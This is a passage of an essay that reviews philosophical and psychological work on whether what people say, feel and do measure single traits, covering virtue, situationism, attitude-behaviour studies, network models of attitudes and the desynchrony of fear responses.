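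Her other well-known case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Driver thinks Huck's sympathy is a virtue because it is a lasting part of his character and leads him to do the right thing. This is a problem for McDowell, who holds that a kind person need not think of his action as kind but must think of it as something like "the thing to do". Huck's virtue still includes right feeling, since his feelings for Jim are what Driver admires in him. Arguably he also sees Jim more clearly than his neighbours do. Because his mistake is in his opinions, an investigator who asked him about his values would have missed the virtue.

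Driver also denies that a virtuous person must take pleasure in acting well. On her view, Ella may be as honest as Dev if her self-control is as reliable as his lack of temptation. A test of conduct could then cover everything that makes her honest, though her feelings might still help predict what she will do. Driver allows that particular virtues may require particular states of mind, and suggests that a generous person may have to realise that she is helping the needy. So even if Driver is right, conduct may not be enough for every virtue.

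### Virtue built from single acts and feelings

Hursthouse and Driver define virtues as traits of character. Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, starts instead with particular acts, desires and feelings. Following W. D. Ross, he thinks that wanting another person's pleasure for its own sake is virtuous even if the person doesn't usually have such desires. On this view, the trait of generosity is just a disposition to generous acts, desires and feelings.

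Hurka imagines a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. No committee would refuse him a medal for bravery just because the act might have been out of character. We can also say "That was uncharacteristically generous of you" without contradicting ourselves. These examples are convincing, and they fit the earlier point that someone can boast out of vanity once without being a vain person.

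Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, reply that it would be just as odd for the committee to award the medal with a note that it implied nothing about the soldier himself. They think that even one act reveals something about the person, as long as we don't assume that character must be firm and unchanging. They quote Montaigne's observation that the same man may charge bravely into a breach and later torment himself over a lost lawsuit. This seems right, but an investigator can learn only a little from one act. The soldier's response to the grenade shows that he cared more about his comrades' lives than his own at that moment, but not how he would respond to a lawsuit or even to another grenade.

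Hurka's view makes it safer to call an act generous, but Hursthouse's warning about calling a *person* generous still applies. Hurka also doesn't think that conduct alone shows an act to be generous. If a companion gives $20 to a homeless person and we then learn that she was only trying to impress us, we no longer call her act generous. His definition of the trait lists acts, desires and feelings together, and leaves open whether people who have generous feelings also tend to act generously.

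### Tests of conduct and the situationist challenge

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tried to measure honesty in children. *Virtue, Character and Situation* (Webber 2006) describes how they gave more than eight thousand children aged eight to sixteen opportunities to cheat in tests, lie about having cheated, fake a record of their athletic performance and steal small amounts of unattended money. Children who cheated in one exam were likely to cheat in another, but there was very little consistency between different types of situation, and exam cheats were not noticeably more likely to steal.

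These tests all measured conduct. Hartshorne and May developed separate tests of what children knew about morality in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. The inconsistency that Webber reports is therefore within the children's conduct, not between what they did and what they felt or said. It suggests that the behavioural track of honesty itself divides into smaller tracks.

However, as John Sabini and Maury Silver have argued, low correlations are compatible with some people being consistently honest. Suppose that 20 children in every 100 never cheat, while each of the other 80 has an even chance of cheating in any situation. The correlation between cheating in one situation and cheating in another would be only about 0.17. It would still be reckless to call a child honest after one test, because 40 of the 60 children who passed would just have happened not to cheat that time. More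 tests would help, especially if they were varied.

Adults' conduct is also somewhat related to their personality scores. People who score higher on the trait Honesty-Humility behave less dishonestly when they have a chance to cheat. Earlier research had already established this effect, and *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies of cheating to get a better estimate of it.

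The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew a more radical conclusion from experiments on adults. According to *situationism*, the psychological theory on which they rely, seemingly trivial features of a situation explain much of what people do. Harman argued that character traits are an illusion. Doris accepted only very narrow ones, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends, which a person might have while being a coward in the same weather with strangers. Webber singles out three kinds of experiment as serious evidence for this view:

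- Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 65 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When the experimenter left and someone posing as another volunteer gave the instructions, only 20 per cent did.
- Students filling in questionnaires heard a crash and a woman crying out in the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent offered help. Of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise, 7 per cent did.
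- Students at a theological seminary passed someone slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those who thought they were late, 10 per cent stopped to help, compared with 45 per cent of those who thought they were on time and 63 per cent of those who thought they were early. Their religious and moral views made no significant difference.

In Webber's reconstruction, Doris argues that if people had traits like compassion, their behaviour in these experiments would vary with how compassionate they were. Instead, it varies with the situation, so Doris concludes that they do not have such traits.

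Webber replies that a trait is a disposition to be *inclined*, with a certain strength, to behave in a certain way, whereas this treats it as a disposition to behave that way. When inclinations conflict, people act on the strongest. Many of Milgram's volunteers sweated, shook or wept as they obeyed, which suggests that they felt compassion but deferred to the experimenter. Their deference seems to have masked their compassion, much as Anna's concern for her son masks her fear of dogs. Someone who recorded only which switches they pressed would have missed their compassion.

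He also uses the seminary figures to argue that people differ. He infers that 10 per cent would help even when late, another 35 per cent would help only if they were not late, another 18 per cent only if they were early, and 37 per cent would never help. But each student made the walk in only one condition, so the figures are compatible both with these four stable types and with students who would behave differently if they made the same walk again.

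An experiment by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen supports Webber better, because it measured more than conduct. They tested whether white men from the southern United States react more strongly to insults than northerners do. In a corridor, a man bumped into some of the participants and insulted them. Nobody responded violently, so a test for violence alone would have found no difference. But levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by an average of 79 per cent in southerners who were insulted and 42 per cent in those who were not. For northerners the figures were 33 per cent and 39 per cent. When asked to finish a story about a man who sees someone trying to kiss his fiancée, 75 per cent of insulted southerners had him injure or threaten the rival, compared with 20 per cent of southerners who had not been insulted.

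Webber concludes that many southerners are disposed to feel inclined towards violence when insulted, but that other inclinations held this one in check. This is a reasonable explanation, but the results are group averages, and the hormone tests and the stories came from separate versions of the experiment. The results don't show that the men whose cortisol rose would also have written the violent endings, and we would need to know that to use one measure in place of the other.

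Talk of inclinations also risks making claims about traits impossible to test. If a man walks past someone in distress, we can always say that he was compassionate but had a stronger inclination to be punctual. Webber answers that inclinations let us predict what people will do in new combinations of circumstances. To check this, someone would have to estimate the strength of a man's compassion and punctuality separately, then predict what he would do when they conflicted.

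Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the data for the sake of argument but thinks the experiments are poor tests of character for three reasons. They leave out how the participants understood the situation, they include behaviour that is only marginally connected with the trait, and they do not treat a virtue as a disposition to respond to good reasons. A child who pockets coins because she thinks nobody owns them does not see herself as stealing, so we would want to know how she saw the coins before counting this against her honesty. Like Webber's reply, this objection could become an excuse for every lapse, but an experimenter can guard against that by finding out how people understand a situation before observing what they do in it.

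These experiments are also limited because they test how people react to something. Webber (2015), in *Character, Attitude and Disposition*, points out that many traits are not mainly reactions. Cruel people aim to make others unhappy, and adventurous people seek out novelty, whatever situation they are in. Staging an accident to see who helps would reveal little about who might cause one.

The challenge also matters less on some accounts of virtue than on others. *Moral Character and Social Science Research* reports that Joel Kupperman doubts that philosophers must accept Harman's picture of traits as broad dispositions. Hurka thinks that situationism doesn't threaten the everyday idea of virtue, because an act done from concern for another person is generous even if that concern would have vanished in a slightly different situation. But someone choosing a babysitter wants to know how she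 will behave next week, and the situationist evidence matters a great deal for that.

### Measuring gratitude on several tracks

Morgan, Gulliford and Kristjánsson (2017), in *A New Approach to Measuring Moral Virtues*, argue that a measure of a virtue should cover thoughts, feelings, attitudes and behaviour. Their Multi-Component Gratitude Measure is a questionnaire with a component for each. The component on thoughts describes a colleague who nominates you for an award, then varies details such as whether the colleague has an ulterior motive or went to great trouble. People rate how grateful they would be in each version, and those who would be grateful in more circumstances get higher scores.

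For the other three components, Morgan and colleagues wrote 119 questions and collected complete answers from 477 people in the United Kingdom. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They kept 29 questions in six groups. Hudecek, Blabst and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Gratitude in Germany*, give an example from each group, along with its original reliability on a scale where 1 would mean that the answers within the group agreed perfectly:

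| Component | Group | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Feelings of gratitude | "I feel grateful for the people in my life" | 0.87 |
| Attitude | When gratitude is appropriate | "I only show gratitude toward people who clearly intended to benefit me" | 0.85 |
| Attitude | Importance of gratitude | "I believe gratitude is an important value to have" | 0.74 |
| Behaviour | Shortcomings | "I overlook how much I have to be grateful for" | 0.82 |
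| Behaviour | Rituals and noticing benefits | "I stop and think about all the things I am grateful for" | 0.92 |
| Behaviour | Expressions of gratitude | "I express thanks to those who help me" | 0.79 |

Morgan and colleagues chose these groups partly by their own judgement. When they set the analysis to produce five groups, the questions about noticing benefits merged with those about the importance of gratitude. They kept the two sets apart because they thought the first concerned behaviour and the second attitudes. But noticing what others have done for us looks more like perception than behaviour, so the components do not match the four tracks of Anna's fear very neatly.

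Morgan and colleagues tested their chosen structure in a second study, with 1,599 people. The fit was good by the usual standards, with an error index of 0.041 (it should be near 0.06 or below) and a fit index of 0.958 (it should be above 0.95). However, the questions about shortcomings were only weakly related to the rest of the behaviour component, which Morgan and colleagues attribute to the questions' negative wording. Hudecek and colleagues found the same overall structure among 508 people in Germany, but could only partly establish that the questions work in the same way in both countries.

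The emotion component correlated at 0.709 with an older gratitude questionnaire that asks mainly about feelings, so scores on the two share about half their variance, as expected if they measure much the same thing. The questions about shortcomings correlated at less than 0.18 with every older measure. Christians scored higher than atheists on grateful emotions, but the two groups did not differ significantly in attitudes or behaviour. The components may therefore be statistically separable, although the difference in emotions was small, accounting for less than 2 per cent of the variance.

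Morgan and colleagues also counted how many of the four components each person scored above average on. People who did so on more components had higher well-being on all three well-being scales. Morgan and colleagues take this as evidence that all four components matter. But when they controlled for personality and the older gratitude questionnaires, the new measure explained only another 1.5 to 2.3 per cent of the variation in well-being.

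The main difficulty is that every score comes from what people say about themselves. *The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology*, a later review of this research, describes the behaviour component as measuring "self-reported" behaviours. People who like to think of themselves as grateful may rate both their feelings and their behaviour highly, which would make the two look more closely connected than they are. The factor analysis shows that people answer questions about their feelings and their behaviour somewhat differently. To find out whether grateful feelings go with grateful acts, researchers would have to compare the answers with what people did, for example by asking their colleagues how often they say thank you.

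## Attitudes and whether words, feelings and deeds measure one thing

Social psychologists have compared what people say with what they do since the 1930s, mostly in research on attitudes. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, describe an attitude as how good or bad someone considers a thing, such as a politician, a church or a snake. Someone who dislikes snakes will presumably say so, feel uneasy near one and keep away. Most early researchers assumed that words, feelings and actions would agree in this way, and that they could use a questionnaire about a church to predict who was likely to attend it.

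### LaPiere's hotels and Wicker's review

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was common. They stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

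Many psychologists have taken these results, which LaPiere published in 1934, to show that attitudes have little to do with behaviour. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that this misreads him. LaPiere took a true attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, so he thought the proprietors had shown their attitudes at the front desk and the letter had failed to measure them. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes LaPiere's complaint that social attitudes, as researchers derived them, were "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation". In the letter, LaPiere asked about a race, but the clerk at the desk had to deal with two travellers and their American friend.

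The comparison is also weaker than it looks. As Dillehay pointed out in 1973, the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. LaPiere also could not have tested whether the replies *predicted* how a place would treat Chinese guests, because almost every place treated them well. His results show a large difference between the average answer and the average act, but they do not show that the tracks are statistically separable, because that would require some places to have refused service and others to have provided it.

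Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, describe a similar study from 2012, in which Howerton, Meltzer and Olson emailed bed-and-breakfasts about a honeymoon booking. Owners declined or ignored the request more often when it seemed to come from a man marrying a man than from a man marrying a woman. When the researchers telephoned other bed-and-breakfasts, every owner accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. It seems to be harder to refuse someone by phone than by email.

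Stephen Corey's 1937 study was a better test of prediction because he compared what the same people said with what they did. He measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a term, then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes had virtually no correlation with how much they cheated.

By the late 1960s there were at least 45 such studies. Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence in 1969 and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were "rarely above .30" and often near zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other explains, so a correlation of 0.30 leaves 91 per cent of the variation in people's behaviour unexplained. Wicker concluded that there was little evidence for stable attitudes that influence both what people say and what they do.

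Some psychologists have since reached a similar conclusion on other grounds. Schwarz (2007) reports their suggestion that attitudes are judgements people form when they need them, not lasting dispositions. On this view, a man who fills in a questionnaire about the church on Tuesday and decides whether to give to its collection on Sunday makes two separate judgements, each based on whatever is on his mind at the time, so we would have no particular reason to expect them to agree.

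A simpler explanation is that people lie on questionnaires. Researchers tried to get round this by disguising the purpose of their questions, or by measuring sweat, heart rate and pupil size. But according to Ajzen and colleagues, plain questions predicted behaviour better than disguised ones in the few studies that compared them. Many of the bodily measures also seemed to show how aroused people were, not whether they liked the thing in question.

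### Campbell's thresholds

In 1963, before Wicker's review, Donald Campbell offered a way to reconcile LaPiere's two results. He thought that refusing by letter and refusing at the desk could both be signs of one prejudice, but that refusing at the desk is harder. A strongly prejudiced proprietor would refuse in both situations, and an unprejudiced one in neither. A moderately prejudiced proprietor would refuse by letter but give the couple a room when they arrived in person. LaPiere's results therefore need not conflict if most proprietors were moderately prejudiced. On Campbell's account, a proprietor would be inconsistent if he turned the couple away and then wrote that Chinese guests were welcome.

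Campbell wanted to measure attitudes with a scale on which anyone who performs a hard act also performs every easier one. This is too strict for real people, who forget, misread questions and have bad days. Florian Kaiser and his colleagues therefore replaced it with a formula due to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which gives only the *probability* of each act. Urban and Kaiser (2022), in *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries*, write it in this form:

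> ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

Here *p* is the probability that a person performs the act, *θ* is the strength of her attitude, and *δ* is the difficulty of the act. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a woman's attitude to protecting the environment has strength 1. Agreeing that recycling is important has difficulty −1, so *θ* − *δ* is 2, the odds are *e*² or about 7.4 to 1, and she agrees with probability 0.88. Giving up her car has difficulty 3, so *θ* − *δ* is −2 and she does it with probability 0.12. One attitude accounts for both her agreeing with the statement and her keeping the car, though someone who saw both might call her a hypocrite.

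We can also use the formula to see which questions are worth asking. A neighbour whose attitude has strength 3 would have a 0.98 probability of agreeing with the statement and a 0.50 probability of giving up his car. The two people therefore differ much more in how likely they are to give up their cars than in how likely they are to agree with the statement about recycling. An investigator who used only easy statements would have trouble telling them apart.

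Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014), in *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, apply the same reasoning to organ donation. In countries where people must send in a card to become donors, about 10 per cent do so. Where people are donors unless they send in a card to refuse, about 90 per cent remain donors. If everybody had to send back a card with a decision, about 30 per cent would be donors. They think that people's attitudes to donation are much the same in all three cases and that only the difficulty of becoming a donor differs. This is plausible for people who have thought about donation. But where donation is the default, a man who never opened the letter also counts as a donor, and his inaction can be mistaken for a favourable attitude.

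If all of LaPiere's proprietors had been equally prejudiced, the formula would give one refusal in 251 visits and 118 in 128 replies only if refusing in person were about 8 units harder than refusing by letter. That is twice the gap between praising recycling and giving up a car. It may be right, since turning guests away means a scene and lost income. But we calculated it from the results we wanted to explain, and some pair of difficulties would fit almost any two percentages, so we need other evidence for the formula.

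If Campbell is right, very few people should perform the hard act without the easy one. Urban and Kaiser used a survey in which 27,998 people in the 28 countries then in the European Union said whether they were willing to pay a little more for environmentally friendly products and whether they had bought any with an environmental label in the past month. Depending on the country, between 37 and 65 per cent were willing but had not bought any, while only 0.2 to 2.4 per cent had bought some but were not willing to pay more. This result fits Campbell's idea but supports it only weakly, because people rarely do something deliberately if they are unwilling to do it, whichever theory of attitudes is correct.

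A more demanding test measures the attitudes of people who say they will do something and then don't. If Campbell is right, their attitudes should be weaker than those of people who keep their word. In 2004 Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal asked people whether they would give money to a scholarship fund, first as a hypothetical question and then for real. Those who agreed only to the hypothetical question viewed giving no less favourably than those who agreed both times. Paschal Sheeran found much the same for physical exercise.

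These results count against Campbell, at least for giving and exercise. His defenders could reply that the attitude measures used easy statements, which a moderately generous person endorses almost as readily as a very generous one. To test this reply, an experimenter would have to measure generosity with harder acts, such as giving up a Saturday to raise money for the fund, and check whether the people who broke their word still scored as high as the rest.

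### Single acts and combined acts

Louis Thurstone, who devised one of the first methods for measuring attitudes, noticed in 1931 that two men may favour something equally but act on that attitude in quite different ways. Ajzen and colleagues give the example of two people who like the church, one of whom donates money while the other gives his time. An investigator who looks only at gifts of money will conclude that the second person's attitude has no effect on what he does.

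Attitudes predict behavior better when researchers add up many different acts. In 1974 Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen measured people's attitudes to religion and asked them which of 100 religious acts they performed. The attitudes were mostly poor predictors of any single act, but they correlated between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total. Since people reported their own acts, the study was partly comparing what they said about their attitudes with what they said about their behavior.

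Russell Weigel and Lee Newman avoided that problem in 1976. They measured the environmental attitudes of a town's residents and, some months later, gave them opportunities to sign petitions, join a litter pick-up and put out recycling each week. Attitudes typically correlated at about 0.3 with a single act, close to Wicker's ceiling, but at 0.62 with an index combining all the acts.

Adding up acts can greatly strengthen their correlation with an attitude. Suppose ten acts each correlate 0.3 with an attitude and have nothing else in common. Any two of them will correlate at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they will look almost unrelated. Yet their total correlates 0.71 with the attitude, because influences that affect only one act, such as the weather or the person's mood that day, mostly cancel out. The gain is smaller when the acts share other influences. Eight weeks of recycling, for example,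 may all depend on whether someone has room for the bins.

The children who cheated in one kind of test but not another may be a similar case. To find out, an investigator would need to combine their scores on the different tests and see whether the total predicted how honest they were elsewhere.

Ajzen and Fishbein advise investigators who want to predict one particular act to ask about that act. Their *principle of compatibility* requires the question and the act to match in action, target, context and time. A woman's attitude to "health" is a poor guide to whether she will go swimming at the local pool on Thursday, but her attitude to swimming there on Thursday should be a good one. In eight studies that varied only how well the question matched the act, the correlation between attitude and act averaged 0.54 for matching questions and 0.13 for general ones.

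Matching a question to a particular act improves prediction of that act, but we may learn less about the underlying attitude. If we ask Anna how she feels about crossing the road to avoid the terrier at number 12, her answer will probably predict whether she crosses, but we will learn little from it about whether she notices dogs in a park or dreads visiting a friend who has one. Even answers to well-matched questions become less predictive over time. Among people asked about using condoms, intentions correlated 0.60 with what they did a month later but only 0.12 with what they did after a year.

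*Attitudes and behavior*, a review of this literature, reaches a more moderate conclusion than Wicker did. Most studies find a positive relationship between attitudes and behavior, but it is too weak for answers about attitudes to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures".

### How unreliable measures hide a link

Part of the weakness that Wicker found may lie in the measures and not in the link between attitudes and conduct. A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when someone repeats it. If either of two measures is unreliable, the correlation between them will be lower than the correlation between the things they measure:

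> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose Anna and a few hundred others fill in a questionnaire about dogs with a reliability of 0.8, and an investigator then watches each of them meet one dog. Whether someone crosses the road on a single occasion depends on the traffic, the dog's lead and much else, so the reliability of this observation might be only 0.2. If the true correlation between the fear people report and their tendency to cross is 0.8, the investigator will see a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32. She might conclude, as Wicker did, that what people say has little to do with what they do.

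Watching ten encounters instead of one would raise the reliability of her observations to about 0.71 and the observed correlation to about 0.60. But she would have a reliable measure only of *crossing*. Ajzen and colleagues stress that a good index also has to cover the whole range of relevant acts, and ten walks down the same street would not capture everything a fear of dogs leads people to do.

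Researchers often use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. In *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?* (2023), Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel surveyed 787 people in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. The survey had 50 questions about what people had done for the environment and 48 statements about the same kinds of act, such as whether they approved of them or intended to do them. After correction for unreliability, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.83, which the researchers take as evidence that both sets measure one attitude.

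When they divided the questions differently, so that each half mixed reports and evaluations, the corrected correlation between the halves was 0.94. If it made no difference whether a question was about deeds or opinions, dividing the questions by type should have given about the same figure, but it gave a lower one. So one main attitude seems to lie behind the answers, but what people say they do also varies somewhat independently of what they say they value. The gap would probably have been larger if someone had observed the deeds, because people may adjust their reports to fit their opinions.

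The correction also has limited use. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the observed one is 0.32, the higher figure measures how closely the two tendencies are related. But an investigator who has seen Anna meet only one dog can predict Anna's questionnaire answers no better than a correlation of 0.32 allows.

### Breckler's snakes

By the time of Wicker's review, many psychologists thought that an attitude had three components: affective (what a person feels), behavioural (what they do) and cognitive (what they believe). This suggested another possible explanation for his findings, that questionnaires had measured feelings when they should have measured the behavioural component.

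Early tests of this idea were discouraging. In 1969 Thomas Ostrom wrote separate sets of statements about the church for each component. The scores correlated so strongly that a later reanalysis by Keith Widaman found virtually no evidence of three distinct components. The statements about behaviour were not much better than the others at predicting whether people went to church or gave it money. But Ostrom's measures were all verbal. People who agree with "I would volunteer" may also agree with "I feel warmly towards it" simply because both are easy ways to express approval.

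Steven Breckler argued in 1984 that a fair test needs measures other than words, and that people should respond to the thing itself and not just to its name. He tested 138 people in the presence of a live snake. He measured affect by their heart rates and reported moods, behaviour by how close they were willing to get, and cognition by their opinions and the thoughts they listed about snakes. A model with three separate components fitted the results well. The correlations between components ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, so even the two most closely related shared only about half their variance.

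Breckler then repeated the study with 105 other people, who answered only in words, with no snake present. The correlations between the components were higher, and the three-component model fitted poorly. Some of the agreement researchers find between feelings, beliefs and conduct may therefore come from measuring all three by questionnaire. This strengthens the earlier doubt about the gratitude questionnaire and is a reason for caution about the correlation of 0.83 from Saxony-Anhalt.

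Snakes may be an unusual case, though. Many people are frightened of a snake they know is harmless, but few are frightened of a church they believe to be a good institution. Breckler's results show that the components of an attitude *can* be partly distinct, but not that they are equally distinct in attitudes to churches, taxes or recycling.

### A common cause or a network

Breckler's correlations were well below 1 but well above 0, so something connects people's feelings, behavior and beliefs about snakes. On the *common-cause model*, one underlying state produces all three. Someone's dislike of snakes makes her heart race, keeps her at a distance and leads her to call them dangerous, but none of these affects the others.

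In *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (2016), Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues use thermometers to explain what this model assumes. Two thermometers in a room agree because both respond to its temperature. If we hold the temperature constant, any remaining variation in one reading is unrelated to variation in the other, and warming one thermometer in our hand has no effect on the other. If one thermometer is perfect, a second adds no information. Dalege and colleagues doubt that attitudes work like this. Believing that snakes are dangerous presumably makes people afraid of them, and learning something reassuring about snakes may change one belief much more than another.

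They instead propose a *network model*, the Causal Attitude Network. In it, an attitude consists of beliefs, feelings and acts that influence one another, with no further state behind them. In one of their examples, Bob first decides that Barack Obama is honest. He then comes to think that Obama cares about people like him, begins to feel hopeful, puts a sticker on his car and votes for him. Each reaction supports those connected to it. If a friend later persuades Bob that Obama is incompetent, the change may spread to his other reactions.

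The mathematics comes from a model of magnets. Each reaction *x* is 1 if the person has it and −1 if not, and each pattern of reactions has an "energy":

> *H* = −Σ *τᵢxᵢ* − Σ *ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*

The threshold *τᵢ* is the person's tendency to have reaction *i* regardless of the others, and the weight *ωᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection between reactions *i* and *j*. The probability of a pattern is proportional to *e*⁻ᴴ, so patterns with lower energy are more common. For example, a model might have two reactions, believing that snakes are dangerous and being afraid of them, with both thresholds at 0 and a weight of 1. *H* is then −1 if the person has both reactions or neither, and 1 if the person has only one. The probability that the person has both or neither is therefore *e* / (*e* + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.88. This probability falls to 0.62 with a weight of 0.25, and to 0.50 with no connection.

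In the terms of the first section, Dalege and colleagues treat the tracks as separable in identity but not in cause. On their view, Anna's fear of dogs consists only of her dread, her crossing, her beliefs and the connections between them. On the common-cause model, her fear is a single state that causes the dread and the crossing.

It is hard to choose between the models using correlations because, as Dalege and colleagues themselves point out, a network can produce the same patterns of correlation as common causes. They analysed what 2,257 Americans thought and felt about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, the 1984 presidential candidates. As they had predicted, similar reactions formed clusters with short paths between them, and the networks were slightly more clustered than random ones. But we would also expect clusters if a few common causes each produced a group of similar reactions.

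Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, reanalysed the same survey with Rasch's formula. They put all 44 reactions on one scale, from favouring Reagan to favouring Mondale, and used it to predict how people later said they had voted. Campbell had worried that it would be circular to infer an attitude from someone's acts and then use that attitude to explain the same acts. Kaiser and Wilson avoided this by leaving votes out of the scale. The scale correctly identified a Reagan or Mondale voter with a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.58 without it. A version with separate attitudes to the two men fitted the answers better, but raised the probability only to 0.88.

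Kaiser and Wilson object that Dalege and colleagues did not try to predict votes. This is a fair criticism, but it does not favour a common cause. If Bob's judgements and feelings about Obama all make him more likely to vote for Obama, adding them up will predict his vote whether or not a single attitude causes them. The survey also recorded differences between people at one time, whereas the models differ on what would happen within one person if something changed.

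Dalege and colleagues add that a strong attitude is a densely connected network. If so, one reaction should be a better guide to the others in people who care about the issue. An experiment by John Sivacek and William Crano fits this prediction. They asked students for their views on a proposed compulsory exam and recorded whether the students signed a petition against it, volunteered to help the campaign and pledged hours of work. Attitudes correlated with the single acts at between 0.24 and 0.42 among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, and at between 0.60 and 0.74 among the third it would affect most. Conner et al. (2020) also report that people whose overall liking for something conflicts with their beliefs about it tend to have less stable attitudes, which fits the network account too. But a supporter of the common-cause model could say that people with a lot at stake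 think harder about the issue and so have a steadier underlying attitude.

To tell the models apart, an experimenter would have to change one reaction directly and see whether the others change too. If the reactions have only a common cause, the others should stay the same, just as warming one thermometer doesn't change the reading on another. If they form a network, the change should spread to the reactions connected to it. In experiments on cognitive dissonance, people who had called a dull task fun for $1 came to rate it as more enjoyable, which is some evidence that changes do spread this way.

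It is hard to change one reaction without also changing the supposed common cause. If Anna practises walking past dogs and her dread fades, the cause may be that she has stopped crossing the road or that she has learned these dogs don't bite. A better test would change her behaviour without teaching her anything about dogs. Suppose roadworks force her to walk on the far side of the street for two months, well away from the dog at number 12, and she keeps to that side out of habit after the roadworks end. If her dread of the dog has grown, avoiding it has probably made her more afraid. If not, avoidance does not increase dread, though other reactions might still influence one another.

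Even if her dread had grown, a supporter of the common-cause model could suggest that avoiding the dog had strengthened an underlying fear, which then produced more dread. To test this, the experimenter could repeat the study with people who take a drug that keeps their dread constant, and measure how quickly they notice dogs. They should become quicker if avoidance strengthens an underlying fear that produces both dread and quicker noticing, but not if avoidance affects noticing only through dread, as it might in a network.

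## How tracks come apart in emotion, delusion and brain injury

Therapists who treat phobias measure the same fear repeatedly as it changes, so they can see whether its tracks change together. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Lang noticed that they often did not. Patients' reports of fear were a poor guide to their heart rates and to what they avoided. He proposed that fear consists of responses in three systems: what people report, what they do (chiefly avoidance) and what happens in their bodies. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues, 2022) quotes Lang's remark that fear "is not some hard phenomenal lump that lives inside people".

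### Fears that change at different rates

In 1974 Stanley Rachman and Ray Hodgson described two kinds of mismatch between these systems. In *discordance* the systems don't match at a given moment, as when a patient reports intense fear but has a normal pulse. In *desynchrony* they change at different rates. Lang had already seen this in early clinical trials, where patients' avoidance and physical reactions decreased before they said they felt less afraid. A therapist who relied on a questionnaire in the third week might have given up on a treatment that was working.

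Desynchrony can arise because one track affects another. In experiments of a kind that O. H. Mowrer introduced, rats' heart rates rose when they began learning to avoid electric shocks but returned to normal once they had mastered the avoidance. People who successfully avoid what they fear also tend to report less fear, yet they may go on avoiding it for a long time. Anna may feel little dread on her usual street because she always crosses in time to avoid dogs. If dread makes her avoid them and avoiding them reduces her dread, her dread and her avoidance could still be almost uncorrelated.

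Treatments can also change one system without changing another. Beta-blockers slow a racing heart and steady trembling hands without necessarily making people less anxious. According to *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli*, people treated by being shown what they fear too briefly to see it consciously may then avoid it less without reporting less fear. In an experiment in *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery*, about 130 volunteers learned to associate a signal with something unpleasant and then had training to undo the association. The training changed their reported fear, their expectations and how strongly they startled, but had no significant effect on their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

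Neuroscientists disagree about why this happens. Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington think that the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, generates all three kinds of response, and that self-report is just the noisiest of them. Joseph LeDoux, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, thinks that the amygdala produces the defensive behaviour and bodily changes, while the feeling of fear comes from a separate process in which a person interprets the situation as dangerous. According to Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, self-report shares at most about 28 per cent of its variance with other measures, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. Noise could account for a figure like that, since unreliable measures weaken correlations, but it less easily explains why patients' bodily responses regularly improve before their reports do.

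The beta-blockers are weaker evidence against a common source than they seem. They act on the heart itself, so they may only mask one effect of the fear and leave it otherwise unchanged.

Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues go further and argue that self-report is the only valid measure of fear, because a person's pulse and behaviour can change without her feeling more or less afraid. This follows if fear *is* the feeling, as they believe. But someone who thinks fear also includes a tendency to run away could accept all their evidence and conclude that fear has several tracks, and that self-report is the best measure of one of them.

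Rachman and Hodgson also proposed that successful treatment should change all three systems together. Early tests, most with very few patients, gave mixed results. Busscher, Spinhoven and de Geus (2020), in *Synchronous change in subjective and physiological reactivity during flight*, followed 77 people through treatment for fear of flying. The patients twice watched a video about flying, then took two simulated flights and two real ones. At each stage they rated their distress from 1 to 10 while sensors recorded their heart activity. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, distress and bodily reactions did not change together more closely as the flights became more realistic. Patients in whom the two changed together did not have less fear of flying than the others at the end of treatment or three years later.

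The study had no control group, and the researchers lost some of the recordings from 15 passengers because of pat-downs at airport security. It measured synchrony by testing whether the passengers whose distress fell most were also those whose bodily reactions fell most. This compares different people, but the idea that an emotion coordinates someone's responses is about what happens within one person.

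### Correlations within a person and across people

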